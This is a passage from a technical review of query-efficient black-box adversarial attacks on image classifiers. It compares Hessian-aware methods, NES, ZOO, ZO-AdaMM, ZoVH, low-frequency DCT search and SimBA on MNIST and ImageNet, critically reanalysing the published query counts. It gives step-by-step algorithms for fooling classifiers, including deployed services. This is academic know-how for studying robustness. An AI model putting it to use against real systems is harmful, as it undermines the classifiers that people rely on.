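The sketched method was more reliable but took almost three times as many queries on a typical image. Its mean query count was lower because of the Gaussian version's failures. If each failure counts as 50,000 queries, as the reported maximum suggests, the Gaussian version averaged about 1,900 queries on the images where it succeeded. Both methods use second differences, so we can't tell from this comparison how either would have performed without curvature.

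## What experiments show about Hessian-aware attacks

To test whether using curvature saves queries, Ye and colleagues compared Hessian-aware search with search that ignores curvature, using the same networks and images from MNIST and ImageNet. They ran the Gaussian and diagonal versions of ZO-HessAware against ZOO and NES. They also ran each ZO-HessAware version with descent checking, which makes the attacker test a step before accepting it.

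### Results on MNIST and ImageNet

The MNIST target was a four-layer network with 98.95% accuracy. Ye and colleagues attacked 10,000 test images with an L-infinity limit of 0.2 and gave up on an image after 50,000 queries.

| MNIST | Targeted: success | Median queries | Mean queries | Untargeted: success | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 42.13% | 15,200 | 17,091 | 77.18% | 13,300 | 16,390 |
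| NES | 44.19% | 7,300 | 10,496 | 81.55% | 5,800 | 8,567 |
| Gaussian | 50.03% | 3,712 | 6,649 | 85.06% | 3,612 | 5,000 |
| Gaussian + descent checking | 56.14% | 2,941 | 6,246 | 88.80% | 2,152 | 3,629 |
| Diagonal | 52.13% | 6,400 | 9,128 | 90.37% | 4,500 | 6,439 |
| Diagonal + descent checking | 55.56% | 3,936 | 7,239 | 91.90% | 2,460 | 4,352 |

Each method attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 random ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and up to a million queries per image. Every method succeeded on more than 99% of the images.

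| ImageNet | Targeted: median queries | Mean queries | Untargeted: median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 39,100 | 45,822 | 12,700 | 14,199 |
| NES | 11,270 | 17,435 | 1,500 | 2,283 |
| Gaussian | 8,748 | 12,257 | 1,212 | 2,259 |
| Gaussian + descent checking | 8,588 | 11,770 | 1,124 | 1,959 |
| Diagonal | 7,400 | 9,123 | 800 | 1,149 |
| Diagonal + descent checking | 6,273 | 8,574 | 561 | 945 |

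In untargeted ImageNet attacks, the median query count of the diagonal version with descent checking was 63% lower than that of NES and 96% lower than that of ZOO. The comparison with NES is more useful. Ye and colleagues seem to have run NES properly, since its median of 11,270 queries in targeted attacks is close to the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues reported for Inception v3 under the same limit. ZOO is designed to keep the L2 distance small, which did not count in this comparison. Chen and colleagues also gave ZOO both an ADAM and a Newton solver, and the description of the experiments does not specify which one Ye and colleagues used.

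The MNIST medians and means include only successful attacks. NES failed in 56% of its targeted attacks, and if each failure counted as 50,000 queries, its mean would be at least 27,900. With failures counted the same way, the means for untargeted attacks are about 16,200 for NES, 11,700 for the Gaussian version and 10,600 for the diagonal version. The Gaussian version has a lower published mean than the diagonal version, but it fails more often.

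Ye and colleagues take the gap in MNIST success rates as a sign that Hessian information helps most when an attack is hard. That may be right, but they didn't run a gradient-based attack to check how many of the images can be fooled within the perturbation limit. They also suggest that deeper networks are easier to fool, but their two tests don't support this because they differ in dataset, perturbation limit and query budget as well as depth.

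### Descent checking

Descent checking changes what the attacker does after estimating a step:

1. Estimate $\tilde g$ from $b$ directions and compute the candidate image $y = x - \eta\tilde g$.
2. Query $y$. If $f(y) \le f(x)$, move there and begin the next step.
3. If the loss has risen, draw some more directions, pool them with the old ones, and compute a new estimate and a new candidate. Query that one.
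4. Keep adding directions until the loss no longer rises or their number reaches a cap. At the cap, accept the latest candidate even if it is worse.

A check that passes costs almost nothing, since the attacker has to query the new image anyway to see whether it fools the classifier. A check that fails improves the direction, because the estimate now averages over more trials. It also shortens the step. With $q$ plain Gaussian directions, the expected squared length of the estimate is

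$$\|g\|^2\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{q}\right),$$

so going from 50 directions to 100 makes the estimate about 27% shorter on MNIST and 29% shorter on an ImageNet-sized image. An attacker who has overshot therefore tries again with a better-aimed and more cautious step.

Descent checking does not require a Hessian. Peng and colleagues' guarantee for plain Gaussian search also relies on rejecting steps that raise the loss. The following table shows the drop in median queries from NES to each version of ZO-HessAware, and then the further drop from adding descent checking.

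| | NES to Gaussian | Adding descent checking | NES to diagonal | Adding descent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 49% | 21% | 12% | 39% |
| MNIST, untargeted | 38% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 22% | 2% | 34% | 15% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 19% | 7% | 47% | 30% |

For the diagonal version on MNIST, descent checking saved more queries than the switch from NES did. Ye and colleagues did not run NES with descent checking, so the headline comparison of 561 queries with 1,500 is between a method that used it and one that could have but didn't. If descent checking also cut the NES median by 30%, NES would take about 1,050 queries. Comparing 800 with 1,500 is fairer because neither figure includes descent checking.

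### Other differences from NES

Even without descent checking, ZO-HessAware differs from NES in its update rule as well as its use of curvature. NES moves every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of the gradient estimate, while ZO-HessAware moves each pixel in proportion to the estimate. How well either rule works depends on the step size, and the experimental section gives no step sizes for any method.

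On MNIST, the two methods also differ in how many queries they use per direction. ZO-HessAware used one-sided differences there, so 50 queries cover 49 directions. NES as published queries the image shifted both ways along each direction, so 50 queries cover 25. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, 49 directions recover 5.9% of the squared gradient on an MNIST image and 25 recover 3.1%. If Ye and colleagues ran NES as published, ZO-HessAware got nearly twice as much gradient information per query, even without using curvature. This could explain much of the Gaussian version's saving on MNIST, but not all of it, since the diagonal version had the same advantage and saved only 12% to 22%.

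The difference disappears on ImageNet, where Ye and colleagues switched to two-sided differences because these worked better. They report no run of ZO-HessAware with the identity matrix in place of $\tilde H$, which would be a cleaner test on both datasets because it would remove the curvature but keep the update rule.

### The Gaussian version and the number of pixels

The Gaussian version had the lowest median query counts on MNIST, but in untargeted ImageNet attacks it lowered the mean by only 1%, from 2,283 queries to 2,259. A likely reason is that ImageNet images have many more pixel values, but this is an inference from geometry that nobody has tested on these attacks.

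With 50 sampled directions, the Hessian estimate captures on average 6.4% of the steepest direction on MNIST but only 0.03% on ImageNet. Reaching 6.4% on ImageNet would take about 9,600 directions, or 19,200 queries, for a single Hessian estimate, whereas the median untargeted attack took 1,212 queries in total.

This explains why the Gaussian version might do worse on ImageNet than on MNIST, but not why it saved as many queries as it did on either. Capturing 6.4% of the steepest direction is hardly enough to explain halving the number of queries on MNIST. On ImageNet, the Gaussian version also cut the mean number of queries for targeted attacks by 30%, although its estimate could have contained almost no information about the steep directions. That saving seems more likely to have come from the update rule or a better step size.

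### Squared gradients without a Hessian

The diagonal version did best on ImageNet, and its "Hessian" is a running average of squared gradient estimates. *ZO-AdaMM* presents a method that uses the same quantity to adapt the step size. In each step, the attacker estimates the gradient $\hat g_t$ from random directions and computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\hat g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\hat g_t^2,$$

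$$\hat v_t = \max(\hat v_{t-1}, v_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}},$$

with the square, maximum, root and division taken pixel by pixel. Here $m_t$ is a running average of past estimates, which evens out some of their noise. The search distribution stays the same in every direction, and only the step changes. If the attacker drops both the memory and the maximum, the step becomes $\hat g_t/\sqrt{\hat g_t^2}$, which is the sign of the estimate, as in NES.

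People who train neural networks usually set $\beta_2$ above 0.9, but for attacks, values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. At 0.3, the current estimate makes up 70% of $v_t$. An average that short cannot smooth out the noise from ten random directions, so it is a poor measure of something as stable as a pixel's curvature, although the maximum does preserve past peaks. The paper's interpretation is that normalizing the current noisy estimate helps the attack.

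The main test used Inception v3 and 100 ImageNet images, with 1,000 steps per image. Each step used one-sided differences in ten directions, which took 11 queries. In the version of the problem that keeps pixel values within their valid range, plain random search first succeeded after an average of 112 steps (about 1,230 queries), compared with 197 steps (about 2,170 queries) for ZO-AdaMM and 229 steps for NES. But ZO-AdaMM changed the images much less. The squared L2 distance at its first success averaged 23.8, compared with 60.3 for plain random search and 82.8 for NES. Success rates were between 76% and 82%.

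In the ZO-AdaMM experiments, scaling by squared gradients made the changes to the images smaller but did not make the attack faster. The researchers had tuned the step sizes to minimize the loss plus a distance penalty, not to reach a first success quickly. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, only required the change to stay within a limit. Their diagonal version also divides by the running average of squared gradients rather than its square root, and uses that average to draw directions. ZO-AdaMM's results neither support nor rule out a speedup from these features.

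The method did better on the longer problem of finding one pattern that fools the classifier on many images at once. After 40,000 steps, its pattern worked on 84 of 100 images, compared with 74 for NES and 78 for plain search, and was also the smallest. In theory, the scaling brings no advantage. For unconstrained problems, the proven bound after $T$ steps is proportional to $d/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{T}$ for plain random search.

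*ZO-AdaMM* also warns that rescaled steps can stall when combined with a limit. Suppose the attacker minimizes $-2x_1 - x_2$ while keeping $|x_1 + x_2| \le 1$, and starts at (0.5, 0.5). A sign step raises both variables equally. Moving back to the nearest allowed point lowers both equally, which returns the attacker to the start, even though raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ by the same amount would reduce the function. Measuring "nearest" with the same rescaling as the step fixes this. An L-infinity limit with a diagonal $\tilde H$ avoids the problem, because clipping each pixel separately then gives the exact nearest point. For the Gaussian version, clipping is only an approximation, which Ye and colleagues accepted because it was simple and worked well.

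### ZoVH and the reuse of queries

Qiu and colleagues tested a newer Hessian estimator, ZoVH (zeroth-order variance-reduced Hessian), in 2026. It takes no second differences. The attacker draws $K$ Gaussian shifts per step, queries the shifted images, and keeps the answers from the last $N$ steps. With $y_j$ as the loss at shift $u_j$ and $\bar y$ as the average of all $NK$ losses, the estimate is

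$$\hat H = \frac{1}{NK-1}\sum_{j=1}^{NK}\frac{y_j - \bar y}{\mu^2}\,u_j u_j^\top .$$

In the two-variable valley, for example, shifts far along $x_1$ give above-average losses, so their directions get positive weights and the estimated curvature along $x_1$ rises. With $N = 1$, the average of $\hat H$ is exactly the Hessian of the smoothed loss $f_\mu$. The attacker also estimates the gradient from the same queries, with a correction that stops a direction's random error from entering both estimates.

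Results from earlier queries add information without requiring new queries, but they describe the loss around earlier images. Reusing them therefore helps only while the image changes slowly, and keeping them for a long time or taking large steps can cancel the benefit.

The attack experiment used a small MNIST network, with results averaged over ten runs. Qiu and colleagues report steps rather than queries, but their settings list three queries per step for every method, so the last column below converts steps to queries at that rate. ZoAR, from *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025), also subtracts an average loss and reuses queries, but only to estimate the gradient.

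| | Estimates a Hessian | Reuses queries | Steps to success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random search | No | No | 1,629 ± 610 | 4,887 |
| HiZOO | Yes | No | 1,045 ± 305 | 3,135 |
| ZoAR, $N=4$ | No | Yes | 538 ± 113 | 1,614 |
| ZoVH, $N=1$ | Yes | No | 536 ± 133 | 1,608 |
| ZoVH, $N=4$ | Yes | Yes | 403 ± 76 | 1,209 |

A real attack would need slightly more queries than these counts. ZoVH never queries the current image, so the attacker needs one more query per step to check whether that image fools the classifier. At four queries per step, ZoVH with reuse takes about 1,600 queries.

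ZoVH needed a quarter to a third as many steps as plain search, but ZoAR needed a third as many without a Hessian. ZoVH with reuse took 25% fewer steps than ZoAR. This is the closest comparison for judging the effect of curvature, since both methods keep four steps of queries and subtract an average. It is better evidence that using curvature helps than anything in Ye and colleagues' tables, though it comes from ten runs on one small network.

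Most of the rest probably comes from subtracting the average loss instead of the loss at the current image, $f(x)$. When shifts are long, curvature raises all the shifted losses by a similar amount. Subtracting the average removes this common amount, which the gradient formula would otherwise multiply by random directions, producing noise. Qiu and colleagues tested the average and reuse separately on four mathematical test functions with 5,000 variables, and found that the average contributed most of the gain and reuse a smaller part.

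With $\mu = 0.5$, ZoVH's typical shift of an MNIST image has an L2 length of 14. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Ye and colleagues' limit of 0.2 allows changes with an L2 length of at most 5.6. ZoVH therefore measured the loss's curvature over a much wider region than a typical attacker may search.

In a similar MNIST attack, *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* reports a 5.9-fold speedup for ZoAR over plain gradient estimates when both used ZO-AdaMM's update. The gain was smaller with Shu and colleagues' refined update, which already reduces noise. Better use of gradient queries can therefore match or exceed ZoVH's entire advantage.

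### Attempts to repeat the ImageNet result

No other group appears to have repeated Ye and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet. Qiu and colleagues left ZO-HessAware out of their tests because HiZOO, a curvature-based method for fine-tuning language models, is the same method when its smoothing factor is 1. But they ran HiZOO with a factor of $10^{-8}$, and they suspect that such a small value made it behave almost like a method without a Hessian in their fine-tuning experiments. HiZOO's result in the table therefore doesn't indicate how ZO-HessAware would have performed.

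Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *AdvMind*, ran the Gaussian version as one of three attacks against a system designed to infer an attacker's target class. They used it only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because they considered computing Hessians for 224 × 224 images infeasible. The attack they describe uses a Cholesky decomposition, which works on the full matrix. Ye and colleagues avoid storing that matrix, so the obstacle was computation, not necessarily the number of queries. Pang and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded before the system identified its target, within ten steps, so their results don't show how many queries a complete attack would take.

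*Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) rescales the gradient with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how the classifier's probabilities respond to changes in the image. On 1,000 ImageNet images, this attack needed fewer queries per success than ZOO, NES and the attack from *Prior Convictions*. The result supports rescaling in general, but it is not direct evidence for Hessian-aware attacks because the Fisher matrix is not the Hessian of the attack loss.

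Attacks that don't use curvature can also do better than NES did in Ye and colleagues' tests. In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), a sign-based random search averaged 687 to 927 queries on three ImageNet networks at the same limit of 0.05. However, it failed on 2.2% to 10.6% of images within 10,000 queries.

Ye and colleagues' 2025 journal version adds experiments on logistic regression, a convex problem that fits the assumptions of their theorems much better than an attack does. The abstract still reports higher success rates and fewer queries for black-box attacks, but it does not mention the diagonal version, which produced the 561-query result.

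## Restricting the search to low frequencies

Low-frequency attacks restrict every trial change to smooth patterns before the first query, whereas Hessian-aware attacks learn which directions matter during the attack. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, took this idea from image compression. The JPEG format saves space because most of what makes a photograph recognizable lies in gradual changes of brightness and colour, while the fastest changes are often noise. They supposed that networks trained on photographs would also respond most strongly to gradual changes, so misleading patterns would be more common among them.

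### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses a fixed set of waves. In a row of $n$ pixels, numbered $i = 0, \dots, n-1$, wave $j$ has the value

$$\phi(i, j) = \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{n}\left(i + \frac{1}{2}\right) j\right]$$

at pixel $i$. Wave 0 is constant, wave 1 falls once from one edge of the image to the other, and wave $n-1$ switches sign at every pixel. In two dimensions, each wave is the product of a vertical and a horizontal one. To find how much of each wave an image contains, first scale the one-dimensional waves to length 1, multiplying wave 0 by $\sqrt{1/n}$ and every other wave by $\sqrt{2/n}$. Let these scaled waves be the rows of a matrix $W$. The weights, or coefficients, of an $n \times n$ image $X$ are then the entries of

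$$V = W X W^\top .$$

This table is as large as the image, with the slowest waves in the top-left corner. The rows of $W$ are perpendicular to each other, so the inverse transform, which adds the waves back together, needs only the same matrix:

$$X = W^\top V W .$$

For a row of just two pixels, the coefficients are $(x_0 + x_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_0 - x_1)/\sqrt{2}$, which measure the overall brightness and the contrast. Their squares add up to $x_0^2 + x_1^2$. The same holds at any size, so a change has the same L2 length in the coefficient table as in the image. (This is not true of the L-infinity distance.)

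To draw low-frequency noise, the attacker fills in only one corner of the table:

1. For each colour channel, make an $n \times n$ table of zeros.
2. Fill the top-left $rn \times rn$ corner with independent Gaussian numbers.
3. Apply the inverse DCT to each table.

The frequency ratio $r$ is the share of frequencies kept along each axis. On a 224 × 224 colour image with $r = 1/8$, the corner is 28 × 28, so the attacker draws 2,352 random numbers instead of 150,528. The highest-frequency wave in that corner has a period of about 17 pixels. At $r = 1$ the result is ordinary Gaussian noise, because the full DCT only rotates the space of images.

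### When a smaller search space pays

Drawing only smooth patterns concentrates the search on fewer dimensions, but the attacker can no longer detect any part of the gradient outside them. Let $k$ be the number of coefficients kept, and let $g_S$ be the gradient $g$ after setting its high-frequency coefficients to zero. The share of the squared gradient that survives is

$$a = \frac{\|g_S\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

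Suppose the attacker measures the slope along $q$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_q$ from this subspace, all perpendicular to each other and of length 1. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, show that the best estimate from these slopes is $\sum_i (u_i \cdot g)\,u_i$, the projection of the gradient onto the directions tried. With $\bar g$ as the gradient scaled to length 1, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is

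$$\sum_{i=1}^{q} (u_i \cdot \bar g)^2 .$$

If the attacker tried $k$ directions, they would cover the whole subspace and this sum would equal $a$. By symmetry, each direction contributes $a/k$ on average, so $q$ directions give an expected squared cosine of

$$\frac{aq}{k},$$

compared with $q/d$ for a search over all $d$ pixel values. The subspace therefore wins if $a > k/d$.

| Frequency ratio $r$ | Dimensions $k$ | Share of the gradient needed | Largest possible gain $d/k$ |
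|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 37,632 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 9,408 | 1/16 | 16 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 1/64 | 64 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 1/256 | 256 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |

At $r = 1/8$, restricting the search helps if the low frequencies hold a little more than 1.6% of the squared gradient. If they held 10%, 50 directions would recover 0.21% of the squared gradient, compared with 0.03% when searching the full space. The formula changes little if the directions are independent rather than perpendicular. Applied to the subspace, the covariance formula of Cheng and colleagues then gives $aq/(k + q - 1)$.

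Having fewer dimensions is not enough, because a randomly chosen subspace holds $k/d$ of the squared gradient on average, which is the break-even point. Consistent with this, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that a label-only attack had a much higher success rate with low-frequency sine and cosine patterns than with about as many random directions.

Cheng, Wu and Zhu also connect the squared cosine to how much an attacker can lower the loss in one step. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a well-chosen step along a unit direction $v$ lowers the loss by at least $(v \cdot g)^2/(2L)$. This guaranteed decrease therefore grows by the same factor as the squared cosine, $ad/k$.

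Many attackers take steps of a fixed length instead, and they gain less. For a short step of length $s$, the loss falls by about $s\|g\|$ times the cosine itself, so the progress per step grows only by about $\sqrt{ad/k}$. At $r = 1/2$, these attackers can save at most half the steps, even if the low frequencies hold the entire gradient.

The restriction also keeps the squared cosine from ever exceeding $a$, however many directions the attacker tries, so a search over all pixels would eventually do better. This takes about $ad$ directions, or 15,000 for $a = 10\%$ on a 224 × 224 image, far more than an attacker tries in one step. Cheng, Wu and Zhu raise the more serious concern that a search confined to a fixed subspace may never reach the best solution. An attack can succeed without the best solution, but only if the subspace contains some misclassified image within the distance limit.

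Researchers can measure $a$ on their own networks, though an attacker can't compute it for a network they have no copy of. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues divided gradients into square tiles and replaced each tile with its average. The cosine between the result and the original gradient stayed relatively high even for large tiles. This averaging is a projection onto patterns that are constant within each tile, so the squared cosine equals $a$ for that subspace. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) report a figure equivalent to $a = 0.25$, or four times the break-even share, in a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions.

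### Are misleading images common at low frequencies?

Guo, Frank and Weinberger first tested low-frequency noise without any search. They added random noise of a fixed L2 length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often a ResNet-50's prediction changed. Low-frequency noise changed the prediction more often than ordinary noise of the same length. They then compared frequency ratios by the area under the curve of success rate against noise length, for lengths up to 20. The best ratio was around $r = 1/8$, and the worst was $r = 1$, which applies no restriction.

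This result fits the subspace formula. If the loss is linear, random noise of length $\rho$ from the subspace typically changes it by $\rho\|g\|\sqrt{a/k}$. A peak near $r = 1/8$ would then mean that $a/k$, the gradient share per dimension, is highest there. However, noise of length 20 moves a typical pixel value by about 5% of its range, and the loss may be far from linear over that distance.

A second test checked whether the subspace contains small enough changes. In this test, Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack had full access to a network but could make only low-frequency changes. This restriction is easy to impose because the gradient with respect to the DCT coefficients is the DCT of the ordinary gradient, so the attacker can compute it and drop the high-frequency entries.

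| Frequency ratio | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared error | Equivalent L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 2.0 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 3.2 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 4.9 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 4.8 |

With 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still fooled the network on every image. Guo, Frank and Weinberger call the changes near-optimal, though they were about 58% longer than those of the unrestricted attack. At $r = 1/32$, the attack failed on almost half the images. The average error was slightly lower than at $r = 1/16$, probably because it excluded those images, which were the hardest.

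These lengths also give a rough estimate of $a$. If the decision boundary were flat, the shortest misleading change within the subspace would be $1/\sqrt{a}$ times as long as the shortest one overall. The squared errors at $r = 1$ and $r = 1/8$ would then imply that the low frequencies hold about 40% of the squared gradient, about 26 times the break-even share. At $r = 1/16$, the estimate is 17%, or 44 times the break-even share, which would make $r = 1/16$ the better choice. The noise test favoured $r = 1/8$, so the flat-boundary estimate can't be exact. But the estimate at $r = 1/8$ would have to be more than about 26 times too high before the restriction stopped helping.

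### The low-frequency Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues moves from a misclassified image towards the original, and it wastes a query whenever a random sideways move crosses back into the correct class. Guo, Frank and Weinberger replaced the Gaussian noise in the sideways move with low-frequency noise. They expected more of the resulting images to stay misclassified, so that the attack would approach the original faster.

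They compared the two versions in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images and up to 30,000 queries per image. An attack counted as successful once the mean squared error fell below 0.001, which corresponds to an L2 distance of 12.27. The low-frequency version took a median of 1,128 queries, compared with 4,020 for the original.

The low-frequency version also uses half as many queries per step, so frequency alone does not explain this difference. The original attack queries the image twice per step, once after the sideways move and once after the move towards the original image. The attacker uses the first result to tune the size of the sideways moves. The low-frequency version fixes that size at 0.2 and makes only the second query.

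The new version takes a median of 1,128 steps, and the original takes about 2,010, or about 1.8 times as many. The rest of the saving comes from using fewer queries per step. The restriction to low frequencies may not explain the whole factor of 1.8, because Guo, Frank and Weinberger found that a large fixed sideways move speeds up the low-frequency walk. But a fixed size may work only because low-frequency moves succeed so often, in which case the restriction also explains part of the saving in queries per step. Running the original attack with a fixed size could have settled this, but they report no such run.

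The same correction applies to a stricter comparison. To reach an average L2 distance of about 7, the low-frequency version needed 2,926 queries on average and the original needed 14,217. The original used 4.9 times as many queries but only 2.4 times as many steps.

The low-frequency version has a clearer advantage when the classifier cleans up each image before looking at it. Guo, Frank and Weinberger tried two such defences, JPEG compression and rounding each colour value to 3 bits. The original attack made no progress against either one, whereas the low-frequency attack reduced the average squared error to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries. Their explanation is that these defences mostly leave low frequencies alone. The extra query cannot account for this result, since halving the cost of a step does not help an attack that is stuck. (They also used the low-frequency version on Google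 Cloud Vision.)

### Choosing the frequency ratio for each image

The best frequency ratio differs between images. Guo, Frank and Weinberger choose it with Hyperband, a method for finding good settings by running several candidates and dropping the weak ones early:

1. Start several runs of the attack with different frequency ratios: 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32.
2. After every 500 steps, stop the half of the runs that have made the least progress.
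3. Continue until one frequency ratio remains, and use it for the rest of the query budget.

They compared Hyperband with using one ratio for all images. With a high ratio, the squared error fell quickly for the first 2,500 steps and then stalled. With a low ratio, it fell more slowly but eventually reached a low value. With Hyperband, it fell quickly at first and kept falling.

The stall at high ratios is surprising because the gradient-based test found shorter misleading changes in larger subspaces. The attack therefore probably stalls because good directions are hard to find at random, not because they don't exist. Near the original image, fewer moves keep the image misclassified, and searching more dimensions makes it harder to find one.

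Hyperband also makes the query count harder to interpret. Four runs of 500 steps take 2,000 queries, which is more than the median of 1,128. Either at least half of the attacks succeeded before Hyperband stopped any run, or the median leaves out the queries of the abandoned runs. Guo, Frank and Weinberger don't specify which. If they left those queries out, a real attacker would need more queries than the published figure.

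### NES with smooth directions

The NES attack of Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues allows a cleaner test. Guo, Frank and Weinberger changed the search distribution in its published code from Gaussian noise to low-frequency noise, with $r = 1/2$ for every image, and kept the gradient formula the same. When the noise comes from the subspace, the estimate averages to $g_S$, the gradient without its high frequencies, and its random error depends on $k$ instead of $d$.

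They ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries per image:

| | Median queries | Mean queries | Success rate | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22,389 | 31,879 | 94.7% | 6.85 |
| Low-frequency NES | 12,444 | 17,558 | 98.6% | 6.92 |

The median number of queries fell by 44%, the success rate rose, and the perturbations were about the same size. Both attacks used the same number of queries per step, so their query counts are directly comparable. The medians include only successful attacks, which if anything understates the gain, since plain NES failed more often.

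NES moves every pixel by a fixed amount in each step, so $r = 1/2$ should reduce the number of steps by a factor of at most about 2. The measured factor of 1.8 is close to this limit. A smaller $r$ would raise the limit, but the results were not very sensitive to $r$, and Guo, Frank and Weinberger chose 1/2 for simplicity.

The final change, though also described as low-frequency, is only approximately so if the attack keeps its usual sign step. The sign of a smooth pattern jumps between −1 and +1 wherever the pattern crosses zero, and these sharp edges contain high frequencies. The attacker therefore searches only smooth directions but can make changes that lie outside the low-frequency subspace.

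Cheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with a plain random-direction attack. In one version they drew a random 50 × 50 colour pattern and enlarged it to the size of the image by repeating pixels. These blocky patterns are not purely low-frequency, but they vary slowly across the image. In untargeted attacks with an L2 limit, the average number of queries for a successful attack was:

| | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
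|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from the full image space | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Enlarged 50 × 50 patterns | 910 | 372 | 429 |

The savings ranged from 30% to 50%, and success rates rose slightly. Ilyas and colleagues found that the attack from *Prior Convictions* benefited in the same way. On Inception v3 under an L-infinity limit, tiled patterns reduced its average number of queries from 1,781 to 1,117 and its failure rate from 11.6% to 4.6%.

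Cheng and colleagues found larger benefits against defended classifiers. Enlarging the patterns raised the success rate of their random-direction attack from 41.5% to 70.4% on images protected by JPEG compression, from 19.5% to 54.9% against a defence that randomly transforms each image, and from 50.3% to 83.7% against a network trained to remove noise. This agrees with the Boundary Attack results, although the attacker here sees scores and uses a different kind of smooth pattern.

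### SimBA

NES and the Boundary Attack both combine many waves in each trial change. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, try one at a time. Their score-based attack, called SimBA, needs a list of perpendicular directions of length 1 and a step size $\epsilon$. For an untargeted attack it works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction $v$ from the list and cross it off.
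2. Query the current image plus $\epsilon v$. Keep the change if the probability of the correct class falls.
3. Otherwise, query the current image minus $\epsilon v$, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither change helps, leave the image as it was.
5. Repeat until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

In a targeted attack, the attacker keeps changes that raise the probability of the target class. The basic version of SimBA changes one pixel value at a time, while SimBA-DCT changes the strength of one low-frequency cosine wave at a time.

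ZOO also works through individual pixel values, but it uses two queries to measure each slope before changing anything. SimBA tests a change directly and keeps it if it works. Guo, Gardner and colleagues report an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. Since an update takes one query if the first sign works and two otherwise, the first sign works about 50% to 60% of the time.

The attacker never uses a direction twice, so two steps can't cancel each other out or pile up in the same place. This also gives a simple bound on the size of the change. After $T$ steps, the total change is

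$$\delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t v_t, \qquad \alpha_t \in \{-\epsilon, 0, \epsilon\},$$

where $\alpha_t = 0$ if neither sign helped. The directions are perpendicular, so all the cross terms $v_s \cdot v_t$ vanish when the sum is squared:

$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^2 \|v_t\|_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^2 \le T\epsilon^2 .$$

The L2 length of the total change is therefore at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$, with equality if every step made a change. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the step size in the experiments, 100 steps change the image by at most 2. Doubling $\epsilon$ makes progress faster, but the bound then reaches 2 after 25 steps. SimBA doesn't enforce a distance limit, so the attacker has to control the size of the change through $\epsilon$ and the number of steps.

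### Why cosine waves helped more often than pixels

Guo, Gardner and colleagues tested how often changing an image along a random direction lowers a ResNet-50's probability for the correct class. Either adding or subtracting the direction lowered it for 98% of low-frequency waves, compared with 73% of single pixel values. The probability also fell faster on average along the waves.

On a smooth loss, one of the two signs always helps if the step is short enough. It can fail at a longer step because of curvature. If the slope along $v$ is $s$ and the curvature is $c$, the two trials change the loss by about

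$$\pm\epsilon s + \frac{\epsilon^2 c}{2},$$

and both raise it when $c > 2|s|/\epsilon$. The waves may therefore do better because their slopes are larger, because the loss curves upwards less along them, or both. The test does not separate these explanations.

The 98% figure also seems too high for a complete attack. SimBA-DCT's average L2 distance in untargeted attacks was 3.06, which corresponds to about 234 successful steps of size 0.2. The median attack used 582 queries, enough to try at least 291 directions, since each direction takes at most two. This check is rough because it compares an average with a median, but it suggests that at least about a fifth of the directions failed to help.

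### SimBA-DCT on ImageNet

SimBA-DCT starts with a list of 2,352 waves ($r = 1/8$). Each time the attacker has tried every wave on the list without success, the list expands by another 1/32 of the frequencies. The subspace therefore grows during the attack, which partly answers the concern that a good solution may lie outside it. At 1.4 to 1.5 queries per wave, the first list lasts for about 3,400 queries. The median untargeted attack finishes well before that, but the median targeted attack needs some of the higher-frequency waves added later.

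Guo, Gardner and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 steps for an untargeted attack and 30,000 for a targeted one:

| | Median queries | Mean queries | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, pixels | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Untargeted, DCT | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Targeted, pixels | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
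| Targeted, DCT | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

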